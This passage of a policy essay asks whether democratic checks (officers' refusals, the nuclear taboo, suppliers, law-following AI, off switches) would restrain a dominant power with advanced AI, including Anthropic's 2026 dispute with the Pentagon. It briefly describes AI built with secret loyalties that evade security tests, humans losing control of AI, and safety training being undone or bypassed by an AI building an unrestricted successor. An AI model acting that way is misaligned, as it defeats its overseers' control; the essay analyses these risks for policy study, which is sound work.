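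The video didn't identify any order as illegal, which left that difficult judgment to service members, who had the most to lose. A senator can find good lawyers and get a quick hearing, but a sergeant ordered to fire may have seconds to decide whether to refuse, and may then have to defend that refusal at a court-martial against a classified Justice Department opinion.

### Professional officers in autocracies

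Autocracies have disciplined officers too, and some have objected to atrocities against foreigners. In 1939 and 1940 General Johannes Blaskowitz, who commanded the German army in occupied Poland, wrote reports protesting the SS's murders of Jews and other Poles. Hitler dismissed his concerns, Blaskowitz lost his command in Poland, and the murders continued.

Democracies have also punished objectors. In 1957 the French army confined General Jacques Pâris de Bollardière to a fortress for 60 days after he publicly criticised its use of torture in Algeria. The French public could still read his criticism and argue about it, whereas Blaskowitz's reports remained secret. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. A military court imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the orders.

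Professional values don't require democracy. Bell, in *What Are the Roots of Restraint?*, surveyed forces in the Philippines and Australia and found that a mixture of briefings, discussion, case studies and field exercises was the most effective way to teach restraint. An autocracy could train its forces the same way. *When Do They Shoot?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, points out that discipline can itself lead to refusal, because senior officers sometimes resist orders they think serve no military purpose. Democracies mainly add support for objectors from legislators and newspapers.

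That support didn't stop the boat strikes, and it doesn't prevent a government from replacing its officers. Dominance could make replacing them less risky. Caitlin Talmadge argued in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that dictators who fear coups promote loyal officers over competent ones, and that a serious foreign threat gives them a reason not to. A dominant power faces no such threat, so its leaders could dismiss experienced officers for saying no without much risk of losing a war, especially if machines did most of the fighting.

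## Nuclear non-use as a case of restraint

Leaders may hold back from using a weapon because they think it is wrong, even if they can replace every officer who objects. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945, and for the first four years after that only the United States had them. Those years are the closest precedent for a democracy that alone holds an overwhelming weapon.

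The precedent begins with the American atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, most of them civilians. President Truman consulted neither Congress nor the public beforehand. After that, the United States did not use the bomb again or force a settlement on the Soviet Union. Stalin rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, helped communists take over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain to hint that he might use atomic bombs, although these particular aircraft couldn't carry them.

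### Why the United States didn't exploit its monopoly

Historians have offered several explanations, and most of them would apply less to a dominant power.

| Explanation | Evidence from 1945 to 1949 | Would it restrain a dominant power? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral restraint | After Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible | Yes, if its leaders felt the same way |
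| Few bombs | The United States had about nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948 | No |
| Doubt about winning | A military committee concluded in 1949 that bombing 70 Soviet cities wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender | No |
| Allies' opinion | Western Europeans feared that the Soviet army would invade them in response | Less, because it could manage without allies |
| War-weariness | The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947 | Less, if machines did the fighting |

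The shortage of bombs and the doubt about winning would probably have been enough by themselves to prevent nuclear use until 1949. Moral restraint is harder to measure. In July 1948 Truman told advisers that the bomb wasn't a military weapon, because it wiped out women and children, and he kept the stockpile in civilian hands. But two months later he let the armed forces go on planning for atomic war.

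Voters weren't holding Truman back. In a Gallup poll in August 1949, only 20 percent of Americans wanted their country to promise never to use the bomb first. The following year, officials wrote in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper, that the public would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. But Schwartz points out that they also expected many Americans, and even more people abroad, to doubt that it was a "just war".

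Because the Soviet army could have hit back in Europe, these four years are only weak evidence of what a democracy would do if nobody could punish it. America's later wars against countries without nuclear weapons are a better test.

### Tannenwald's evidence for a taboo

Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argued that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. She thinks governments are also restrained by a *nuclear taboo*, a shared belief that using these weapons is wrong in itself. Because the taboo is a belief rather than a behaviour, decades without a nuclear attack don't prove that it exists. Tannenwald claims that no explanation of the restraint is complete without the taboo, but not that the taboo explains most of it.

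In the Korean War, American forces fought North Korea and China, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Truman said in November 1950 that using the bomb was under active consideration, and Britain's prime minister flew to Washington in alarm. Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, was more willing to use it. According to the minutes of a March 1953 meeting, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. This is good evidence that they felt constrained by other people's moral objections, because they were speaking privately and wished the objections would go away. But they also had practical reasons for restraint, including a lack of good targets, a wish to save bombs for a war in Europe and fear that the Soviet Union would join in.

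In Vietnam, the United States dropped explosives equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs and lost the war without using a nuclear weapon. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary until 1968, later wrote that he had privately advised two presidents never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson stopped military planning for their possible use near a besieged American base. Not everyone shared McNamara's view. In April 1972 a White House tape recorded Richard Nixon suggesting a nuclear bomb to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. When Kissinger replied that it would be "too much", Nixon told him to think big.

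Tannenwald argues that US officials largely took the nuclear taboo for granted by the 1991 Gulf War. Her 2007 book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, examines why the United States didn't use a small nuclear weapon on Iraqi troops in the desert, where it might have killed few civilians and Iraq couldn't have responded in kind. General Colin Powell, the country's top military officer, had his staff study the option at the defence secretary's request. He later wrote that the results unnerved him and that he had the study destroyed. But the study also found that seriously damaging a single armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. The United States was also winning easily without them, so this case shows little about what it would have done if it had needed them.

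### Paul's tradition of non-use

T. V. Paul argued in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that "taboo" is too strong a word for this restraint, because leaders did consider nuclear attacks, which a taboo would have made unthinkable. In Paul's account, they held back largely because they feared for their country's reputation, and each decision not to use nuclear weapons made the next leader more reluctant to break the tradition.

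There is plenty of evidence that American officials worried about how their allies would react to the use of nuclear weapons. In 1954, when they considered using them to help the French army besieged at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, one diplomat predicted a "great hue and cry throughout the parliaments of the free world", a remark Schwartz quotes from Paul's book. Dulles said that using them over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". A 1966 report for the American government warned that using them in Vietnam might lead Japan to abandon its treaty obligations.

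Outsiders would be much safer if Tannenwald is right than if Paul is. A leader who thinks a nuclear attack is wrong still has that reason to refrain when nobody can retaliate, but a leader who fears losing allies has less reason to refrain once the country no longer needs them. The two accounts overlap, however, since a nuclear attack would damage a country's reputation partly because people already think such attacks are wrong.

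### How to tell a taboo from deterrence

Fear of retaliation alone wouldn't stop a nuclear-armed state from using its weapons when they were useful and nobody could hit back. Tannenwald lists several wars that this fear doesn't seem to explain. Britain didn't use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union didn't use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Countries without nuclear weapons have also attacked countries that had them, perhaps because they expected the taboo to protect them.

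These cases are ambiguous evidence of restraint. The Soviet Union and China backed North Vietnam, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to fighting guerrillas or recovering islands inhabited by one's own citizens. A better test would be a war in which the enemy had no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed backers and a nuclear attack was clearly the most effective option, but such a war is hard to find.

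Private records are the best evidence for telling a taboo from a concern for reputation. Officials who consider the political damage a nuclear strike would do and decide it is too great are protecting their reputation, while an unwillingness even to list a strike as an option is closer to a taboo. Public statements that nuclear weapons are immoral prove little, because leaders benefit from making them whether or not they believe them.

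Even perfect records might not fully separate the causes, because, as Tannenwald points out, practical constraints may depend on moral ones. For example, public opinion restrains a president from using a nuclear weapon only if the public already objects to its use.

### Experiments on aversion to nuclear weapons

Researchers can test whether ordinary people object to nuclear weapons as such by changing the weapon and keeping everything else the same. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The strike would kill about 1,000 civilians whether the United States used nuclear or conventional weapons. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of people preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about 51 percent preferred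 the nuclear strike. Most people preferred to avoid nuclear weapons when conventional ones would work as well, but many stopped objecting when the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed.

In four experiments in 2021, Schwartz varied which country carried out the strike. The target was a terrorist group's laboratory in three of them and, in the other, the Iranian city from the experiments on killing civilians. The table shows how many people approved of a nuclear strike by each country.

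| Who was asked | Target | Their own country | An ally or partner | An unfriendly country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Terrorist laboratory | 53.8% | 54.3% (France) | About 40% (Russia) |
| Americans | Iranian city | 53.7% | 48.9% (Israel) | Not asked |
| Indians | Terrorist laboratory | 55.7% | 54.5% (United States) | Over a third (Pakistan) |

None of the differences between how people judged their own country and how they judged its ally or partner was statistically significant. Schwartz had predicted that people would judge their allies more harshly. The results suggest that Dulles may have overestimated how angry allied publics would be about a nuclear attack, at least if they also feared the enemy. But leaders act on the reaction they expect, so a mistaken fear of losing allies can still prevent an attack.

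People can also approve of a nuclear strike without preferring it to the alternatives. Only 40.1 percent of Americans preferred an American nuclear strike on the Iranian city to continuing the ground war, and only about a third preferred it to bringing the soldiers home. In the fourth experiment, 72.8 percent of Americans approved of a conventional strike on the laboratory, and 62.9 percent approved of a nuclear one. The difference of about 10 percentage points is a rough measure of how much they minded the weapon itself.

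In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) found a much stronger aversion. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 Americans about attacking a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a war with Japan. Each person rated 20 possible strikes, in pairs, from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval). The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

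With the other features held constant, approval was 0.91 points lower for a nuclear strike than for a conventional one. It was 0.76 points lower for biological weapons, 0.73 for chemical weapons and 0.24 for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.57 points, and raising the chance of success to 95 percent increased it by only 0.18. When people had to choose between a nuclear strike that was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear strike that was less likely to, 76 percent chose the non-nuclear strike.

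Some of this aversion may still come from concern about consequences. People may imagine more deaths when they read that a nuclear weapon would kill "some" people than when they read the same about a conventional one. China and Russia could also respond with their own nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues doubt that fear of retaliation explains the ranking, because people thought a significant counterattack was about as likely after a conventional strike as after a chemical one, and slightly more likely after a biological strike than after a nuclear one. But the researchers didn't ask how bad the counterattack would be, and people may have expected a nuclear strike to provoke far deadlier retaliation.

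The enemy's ability to retaliate may also help explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. Americans were most willing to use nuclear weapons against terrorists in Syria, who had none to retaliate with. A dominant power's voters would face no enemy able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The experiments therefore suggest that these voters would have some aversion to using nuclear weapons, but might support using them anyway if there were a strong military reason.

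### What democracy contributed

Autocracies have also refrained from using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union didn't use them in Afghanistan, and China didn't use them in its 1979 war with Vietnam. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use them first, while the United States has refused to make such a general promise. Tannenwald notes that the United States has seriously considered or threatened nuclear attacks on more occasions than any other country, and it is the only one to have carried them out.

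This record doesn't show that democracies are worse. The United States has had nuclear weapons the longest and has promised to defend many allies with them. No autocracy has been the only country with nuclear weapons, so nobody knows what Stalin would have done with a four-year monopoly. But non-use alone gives no reason to prefer a democratic superpower.

Democracy's clearest contribution was probably to let people campaign against the bomb. Tannenwald writes that protest movements did much to create the taboo against using nuclear weapons, despite long resistance from the American government. In 1954 an American nuclear test in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. More than 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. They had no vote in the United States, but they were free to protest at home, and the American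 government wanted Japan as an ally.

The Soviet Union also helped spread the norm. In 1950 it had far fewer bombs than the United States, so it had a strong interest in making the bomb shameful. That year it backed the Stockholm Appeal, a worldwide petition for a ban on atomic weapons. Organisers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures, though many people in communist countries had little choice about signing. A dominant power would have no rival strong enough to run a campaign on that scale, unless weaker countries combined to do it.

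Surveys also give little reason to think that only democratic publics dislike nuclear weapons. Before 2022, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians disapproved more of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a war with NATO. They repeated the study after the invasion of Ukraine, when prominent Russians were calling for nuclear strikes. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russians' approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO had not changed significantly. Smetana and Onderco suggest that the threats made nuclear war seem more normal but also made people more afraid of NATO's response, and that these effects cancelled out. If so, part of the Russian public's restraint depends on NATO's ability to retaliate.

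A June 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries asked whether the use of nuclear weapons can be morally justified. Overall, 45 percent strongly disagreed, which is a reasonable measure of belief in the taboo against nuclear use. The figure was 28 percent in China, 31 percent in Saudi Arabia and 37 percent in Egypt. Among democracies, it was 25 percent in India, 36 percent in France, 38 percent in the United States and 44 percent in Britain. American respondents were therefore somewhat more likely than Chinese respondents to reject nuclear attacks completely, but about as likely as Egyptian respondents.

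Many survey respondents abandoned the principle when given a reason to. Across all 24 countries, 53 percent said they would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on one of its allies. Chinese leaders can ignore their public more safely than American leaders can, but the American public might not ask for much more restraint on this question.

### What carries over to AI

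Nuclear weapons were unusually easy to form a taboo about because their harm is sudden and visible, and its cause is unmistakable. Readers of the journalist John Hersey's 1946 New Yorker article about six survivors of Hiroshima knew exactly what had burned the survivors. The rule is also simple. Any nuclear explosion in a war breaks it, so nobody has to argue about how much use is acceptable.

Many uses of AI have none of these features. Surveillance and propaganda do their damage gradually, and people may never learn that software singled them out. Strikes on targets chosen with the help of AI use ordinary bombs, so they look like any other strike. After the strike on the school in Minab, people outside the American military couldn't tell whether AI had played a part. A rule against using AI in war would also be far less clear than a rule against nuclear weapons, because armies use AI for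 tasks as different as translation and repairs.

Allison and colleagues note that AI targeting and advanced cyber weapons may not yet have faced the public backlash and persistent campaigning that built the aversion to weapons of mass destruction. Cyber attacks were the most popular option in their experiment, even though participants were told how many people each strike would kill. People would probably object to a disease designed with AI, because they already object to biological weapons. Other uses of AI, such as drone swarms killing thousands of people in a city in one afternoon, could provoke a reaction like the one to Hiroshima, but a norm created that way would come too late to protect the first victims.

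The nuclear taboo might make some AI attacks easier to justify. Tannenwald warned that condemning one kind of weapon can shield others from criticism. A dominant power that used AI to disable another country's missiles and power stations would not break the taboo, and its leaders could call the attack humane because it involved no nuclear weapons.

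## How AI weakens these checks and what could replace them

Practical limits on force have helped sustain norms like the nuclear taboo. A government needed many people to fight for it, some of them would die, decisions took days or weeks, and rivals could hit back. AI could weaken each of these limits.

### Fewer people to refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power at home. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. People who build AI could give it secret loyalties that security tests miss and that emerge later. Or a few officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack. A coup once needed the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom might have refused or talked, but these plotters would need very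 few.

The argument applies only partly to force abroad. Soldiers are often unwilling to fire on their fellow citizens, but governments have usually found enough people willing to fight foreigners. Refusal has therefore protected foreigners less, so they have less protection to lose.

Outsiders might lose more from the disappearance of human witnesses, since soldiers exposed both My Lai and Abu Ghraib. A machine could record far more than a soldier remembers, but the government would own the recording.

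The need for manpower has also protected countries from foreign rule. By a common military rule of thumb, an occupier needs about 20 troops and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 600,000 for a country of 30 million. The prospect of an occupation probably helped persuade Washington to leave Venezuela's army and police in place. Drones and surveillance software might let a dominant power rule a country even if it can't spare the troops to occupy it.

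Machines also replace soldiers who might die, which in Caverley's model removes much of voters' reason to refuse a war. How far this goes depends on how powerful AI becomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' forecasts into three groups. In one, the first country with superintelligence can disarm its rivals with little or no loss to itself. In another, humans lose control of AI. In the third, AI takes over many jobs without overturning the military balance. A strong state could then still fight weak ones with fewer casualties, but it would have to be careful with other strong states.

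### Less time to decide

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that faster technology doesn't make people or institutions faster. It quotes Robert Kennedy on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers argued for most of a week before he announced a naval blockade. Robert, who took part, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". If AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade, elections and court hearings would mostly keep their old schedules, and it would be as if people had lived through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

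AI sped up the choice of targets in the American air strikes on Iran, according to reports that Jungherr and colleagues cite. The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

A human decision is a weak safeguard if the person making it has too little time to think. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and ten officers review them in 12-hour shifts. Each target would get about seven minutes, which is enough to read a summary but not to find out whether a building has become a school. Giving each target an hour would take more than 80 officers. Jungherr and colleagues point to research suggesting that people who supervise automated systems can become less aware of what is happening and find it harder to step in. Time pressure in war makes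 this worse.

Armies could also use the time that software saves to recheck old targets, which could protect civilians and might have prevented the Minab strike. But a commander who wants to overwhelm an enemy in the first few days has a strong reason to use that time on more targets instead.

### Whether a democracy can promise restraint

Rivals' ability to retaliate has protected many people who had no vote in the country threatening them. To replace that protection, a state on its way to dominance could promise restraint. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use AI to end other countries' independence. They mainly worry that a frightened rival might start a war to stop the United States from getting AI that could do this.

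This example uses invented numbers in a version of their model. Peace is worth 0 to both sides, and each would lose 20 in a preventive war. If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage and used it to crush the rival, the rival would lose 100. An aggressive American government would gain 60, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The United States promises not to crush the rival and would face a penalty for breaking its word.

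| American government | Penalty for breaking the promise | Payoff from crushing the rival | Payoff from keeping the promise | Does it keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 10 | −10 | 0 | Yes |
| Aggressive | 10 | 50 | 0 | No |
| Aggressive | 70 | −10 | 0 | Yes |

The rival can't tell from the promise which kind of government it faces, because an aggressive government would make the same promise. That government would avoid a war in which it would lose 20, and it could still collect 50 later. The rival can rely on the promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain, which is 60.

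It is hard to make the penalty large enough, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. The penalty has to outweigh what the United States could gain after AI has transformed its power, and a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial by then.

Audience costs, the usual penalty for breaking a public promise, may be much too small here. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but a dominant power might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country that grows rich peacefully may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

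Paying a large sum in advance to show good faith doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, an aggressive government would pay up to 80 to wait and attack later rather than fight now. But a restrained government would rather accept a war that leaves it 20 worse off than pay 80, so no payment can distinguish the two.

The *type shift problem* is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Its leaders might be replaced, or the same leaders might become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance. In the example, if a rival thinks it will be crushed with probability p if it waits, then waiting loses it 100 × p on average. Fighting loses it 20, so it waits only if p is 20 percent or less.

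Elections make it harder for a rival to rely on a president's restraint, because voters can remove a restrained president as well as a dangerous one. The presidency can change hands every four years, so a rival that trusts one president still has to guess about the next. The rival can at least follow an open political debate and see some changes coming, which is harder with a dictatorship.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to crush anybody. Suppose the rival puts the first two chances at 80 percent each and the third at 40 percent. The chance that all three are true is then about 26 percent, and the rival attacks. If new American safeguards lowered the third chance to 30 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 19 percent, and the rival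 would wait. The safeguards wouldn't have to make betrayal impossible, and they might not have to last forever, because the rival may expect to catch up.

This reasoning gives the United States a motive to reassure China or Russia, whose attack would do serious harm, but not a country too weak to threaten a preventive war. Even for strong rivals, the motive disappears once the United States can defeat them without serious loss.

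### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Even if a government no longer needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, it may still need that of an AI supplier, because few companies can build the most capable AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an early test of whether a supplier can restrain a government.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

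That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, a legal category for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second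 treated it as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports.

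This was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had given it no chance to respond first. The official case against Anthropic was a four-page memo warning that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. The evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access the model once the Pentagon had it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memo's author wrote "I think we are very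 close here" in an email to Amodei about a contract.

The case in Washington, by contrast, has so far gone against Anthropic. In April a federal appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, in the majority, wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence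 work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

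### Whether a supplier is a democratic check

The government argues that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", as Hegseth put it. This argument is serious because voters can't remove Amodei, and a company that could forbid a cruel operation could also forbid a justified one, or trade its consent for political favours. The Pentagon also said that Anthropic had told it to call for permission if it needed an exception to the limits, which could be disastrous during a missile attack.

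Amodei agrees that the government, not a company, makes military decisions. Declining to sell a product for an operation is also different from vetoing the operation. A private citizen may refuse to build weapons without claiming to command the army, and the government can buy from someone else. The argument from elections is stronger against a supplier that secretly sabotages its product, or that is the only possible supplier, than against one that states its terms before signing.

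The phrase "all lawful uses" also sounds more restrictive than it is. The executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and they approved the boat strikes. A supplier that agrees to the phrase is accepting those lawyers' judgement, unless a court or Congress overrules them.

Anthropic's limits protected foreigners much less than the dispute might suggest. The surveillance limit covered only Americans. The ban on autonomous killing protected foreigners too, but Anthropic defended it largely on the grounds that Claude made too many mistakes, a reason that will weaken as models improve. Both limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which shows how little one company's refusal can achieve when a competitor is ready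 to replace it.

The dispute informed the public about what the Pentagon wanted, and a company in China would be far less likely to defeat its government in court. But the rights that Judge Lin enforced belonged to Anthropic, so foreigners whom the military watches or bombs benefit from them only if the company chooses to object.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A government could build the refusal into the AI itself instead of relying on the supplier. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It warns about "AI henchmen", agents that would serve their bosses without regard for the law. Earlier proposals required programmers to translate each law into code. Current models can read laws in ordinary language, so developers could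 train them to follow a much wider range of laws.

Such a system could do better than people in some cases. An AI trained on the Pentagon's law of war manual might have refused to fire the second missile at the survivors of the September 2025 boat strike, and it would have had no career to protect. Officers also vary in whether they refuse an order, as they did around Kafr Qasim, while copies of one AI system would probably respond to the same order in much the same way. That consistency is dangerous if the system obeys orders it should refuse.

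The first missile is a harder case, because most outside experts rejected the Justice Department's opinion that the campaign was lawful. If the AI has to accept the department's opinion, it fires. If it follows its own reading of the law, software is overruling an elected government on whether the country is at war. As a compromise, it could refuse until a judge rules on the dispute, but American judges have been very reluctant to rule on attacks abroad.

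Law-following AI would mainly enforce the law of the state that runs it. American criminal law covers some harm to foreigners, including torture and certain war crimes, but the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect a Kenyan in Nairobi from American surveillance. An AI that followed it perfectly could still read all her messages.

### Off switches and respect for sovereignty

Amodei suggests that a court or a legal review panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. He would also consider training the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight.

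An off switch works only if its holder knows about an attack before it is over. A court that waits for someone to sue would be too late to stop a ten-minute strike. A standing panel with access to military plans would have a better chance, especially if the weapons stayed locked until it approved their use. Nuclear weapons already have locks against unauthorised firing, but Patell and Guest point out that these stop individuals, not the military as a whole. The panel would need to be independent of the president and legally required to consider foreign deaths. Without that requirement, it could approve a massacre abroad after checking only that the president had authority to order it.

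Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. The rule could draw on commitments the United States has already made, such as those in the UN Charter. It would cover outsiders more directly than domestic law does, but it would primarily protect their states. A dictator could invoke sovereignty while killing his own people, and a government could consent to American drone strikes on its territory.

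A specification is also easy to change. Training doesn't always produce the behaviour that the specification describes, and someone with access to a model's internal settings can cheaply undo some of that training. Another country would have to verify that the model follows the rule, that nobody has altered it, and that there is no secret model without the rule. An AI that respects sovereignty might also help build a successor that doesn't.

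One of their more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, which would give foreigners some leverage. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States seems very unlikely to agree to this today, and it might take the chips back by force.

| Replacement | Whose rules it enforces | Protection for outsiders | Who could remove it |
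|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Mainly those of the state using it | Only where that state's law covers them | The government that runs it |
| Off switch held by a court or panel | Those of the state whose judges hold it | Depends on the holder's legal duties | The legislature, or an executive that ignores the holder |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | International promises, as the developer words them | Protects states more than individuals | The developer or the government |
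| AI chips held abroad | The terms agreed with the host | Covers whoever the agreement names | The host, or the dominant power by force |

Each of these designs could also protect people abroad. Congress's 2005 ban on cruel treatment already protects foreign prisoners abroad, and a similar law could bar autonomous weapons from attacking civilians anywhere and require them to report every death to a body outside the executive. Software could apply these rules in every strike, but legislators would first have to decide that they owe foreigners this protection.

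## Procedures, rights or values: where the moral difference lies

Whether legislators owe foreigners any protection depends partly on what makes democracy better than autocracy. It could be the way democracies make decisions, the rights they protect, or what their citizens and leaders believe. Philosophers have developed these answers mainly for people who live under the same government, and each has problems when applied to outsiders.

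### Fair procedures and people who took no part

Thomas Christiano argues that democratic procedures give a government authority, so that citizens have a duty to obey even laws they think are mistaken. His *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) starts from the fact that people disagree about justice but have to live under the same laws. He argues that unless everyone has an equal say, they cannot all see that their society treats them as equals. Christiano calls this standard *public equality*, and it also requires basic liberal rights and a minimum income. A majority decision that clearly violates those rights destroys the reason for obeying it and so has no authority, even if the legislature only stops one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two.

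The argument works best when people have roughly equal stakes in a decision. Christiano thinks citizens of a modern state usually do, because they live in a *common world*, where nearly all of each person's basic interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. The stakes can be very unequal when a dominant power makes decisions about outsiders. Suppose its 300 million citizens vote to divert a river, which saves each of them $10 a year and ruins five million farmers in the country downstream. The farmers have no vote, though each has far more at stake than any citizen. The vote may be fair to the citizens, but it gives the farmers no reason to accept the result. David Estlund describes democracy as a pattern of subjection in which each person is subject to the citizens collectively, but the farmers are subject to those citizens without being among them.

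Christiano strongly rejects the philosopher Cindy Holder's suggestion that peoples in separate common worlds would have no moral reason to include one another in their decisions. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, he says he wants to apply democratic principles to the international system while keeping states central to it. Lefkowitz, in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), argues that countries don't yet depend on each other enough for justice to require a common legal order that greatly weakens their sovereignty.

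A dominant power could change that. Christiano points out that states helped to create common worlds by bringing people under the same laws, courts and schools. If a dominant power came to control other countries' electricity, medicine and defence, the people of those countries would share a common world with its citizens. Christiano's reasoning would then seem to support giving those people a vote.

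The other main argument for procedures is that accountable governments correct their mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Politicians who need poor people's votes risk losing office if they let those people starve.

The word "independent" matters here. In 1943, two to three million people died in a famine in British-ruled Bengal. Britain had a parliament and newspapers that could criticise ministers, and Bengal had an elected provincial government. But the ministers in London who decided how many ships to spare for grain didn't need votes from Bengal.

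Outsiders can still benefit from elections by accident. A president who blockades a foreign country may lose office over the price of food at home, and the next president may lift the blockade. This is an advantage over a dictator who stays for 40 years, but it won't help if both main parties support the blockade.

### Rights that bind whoever governs

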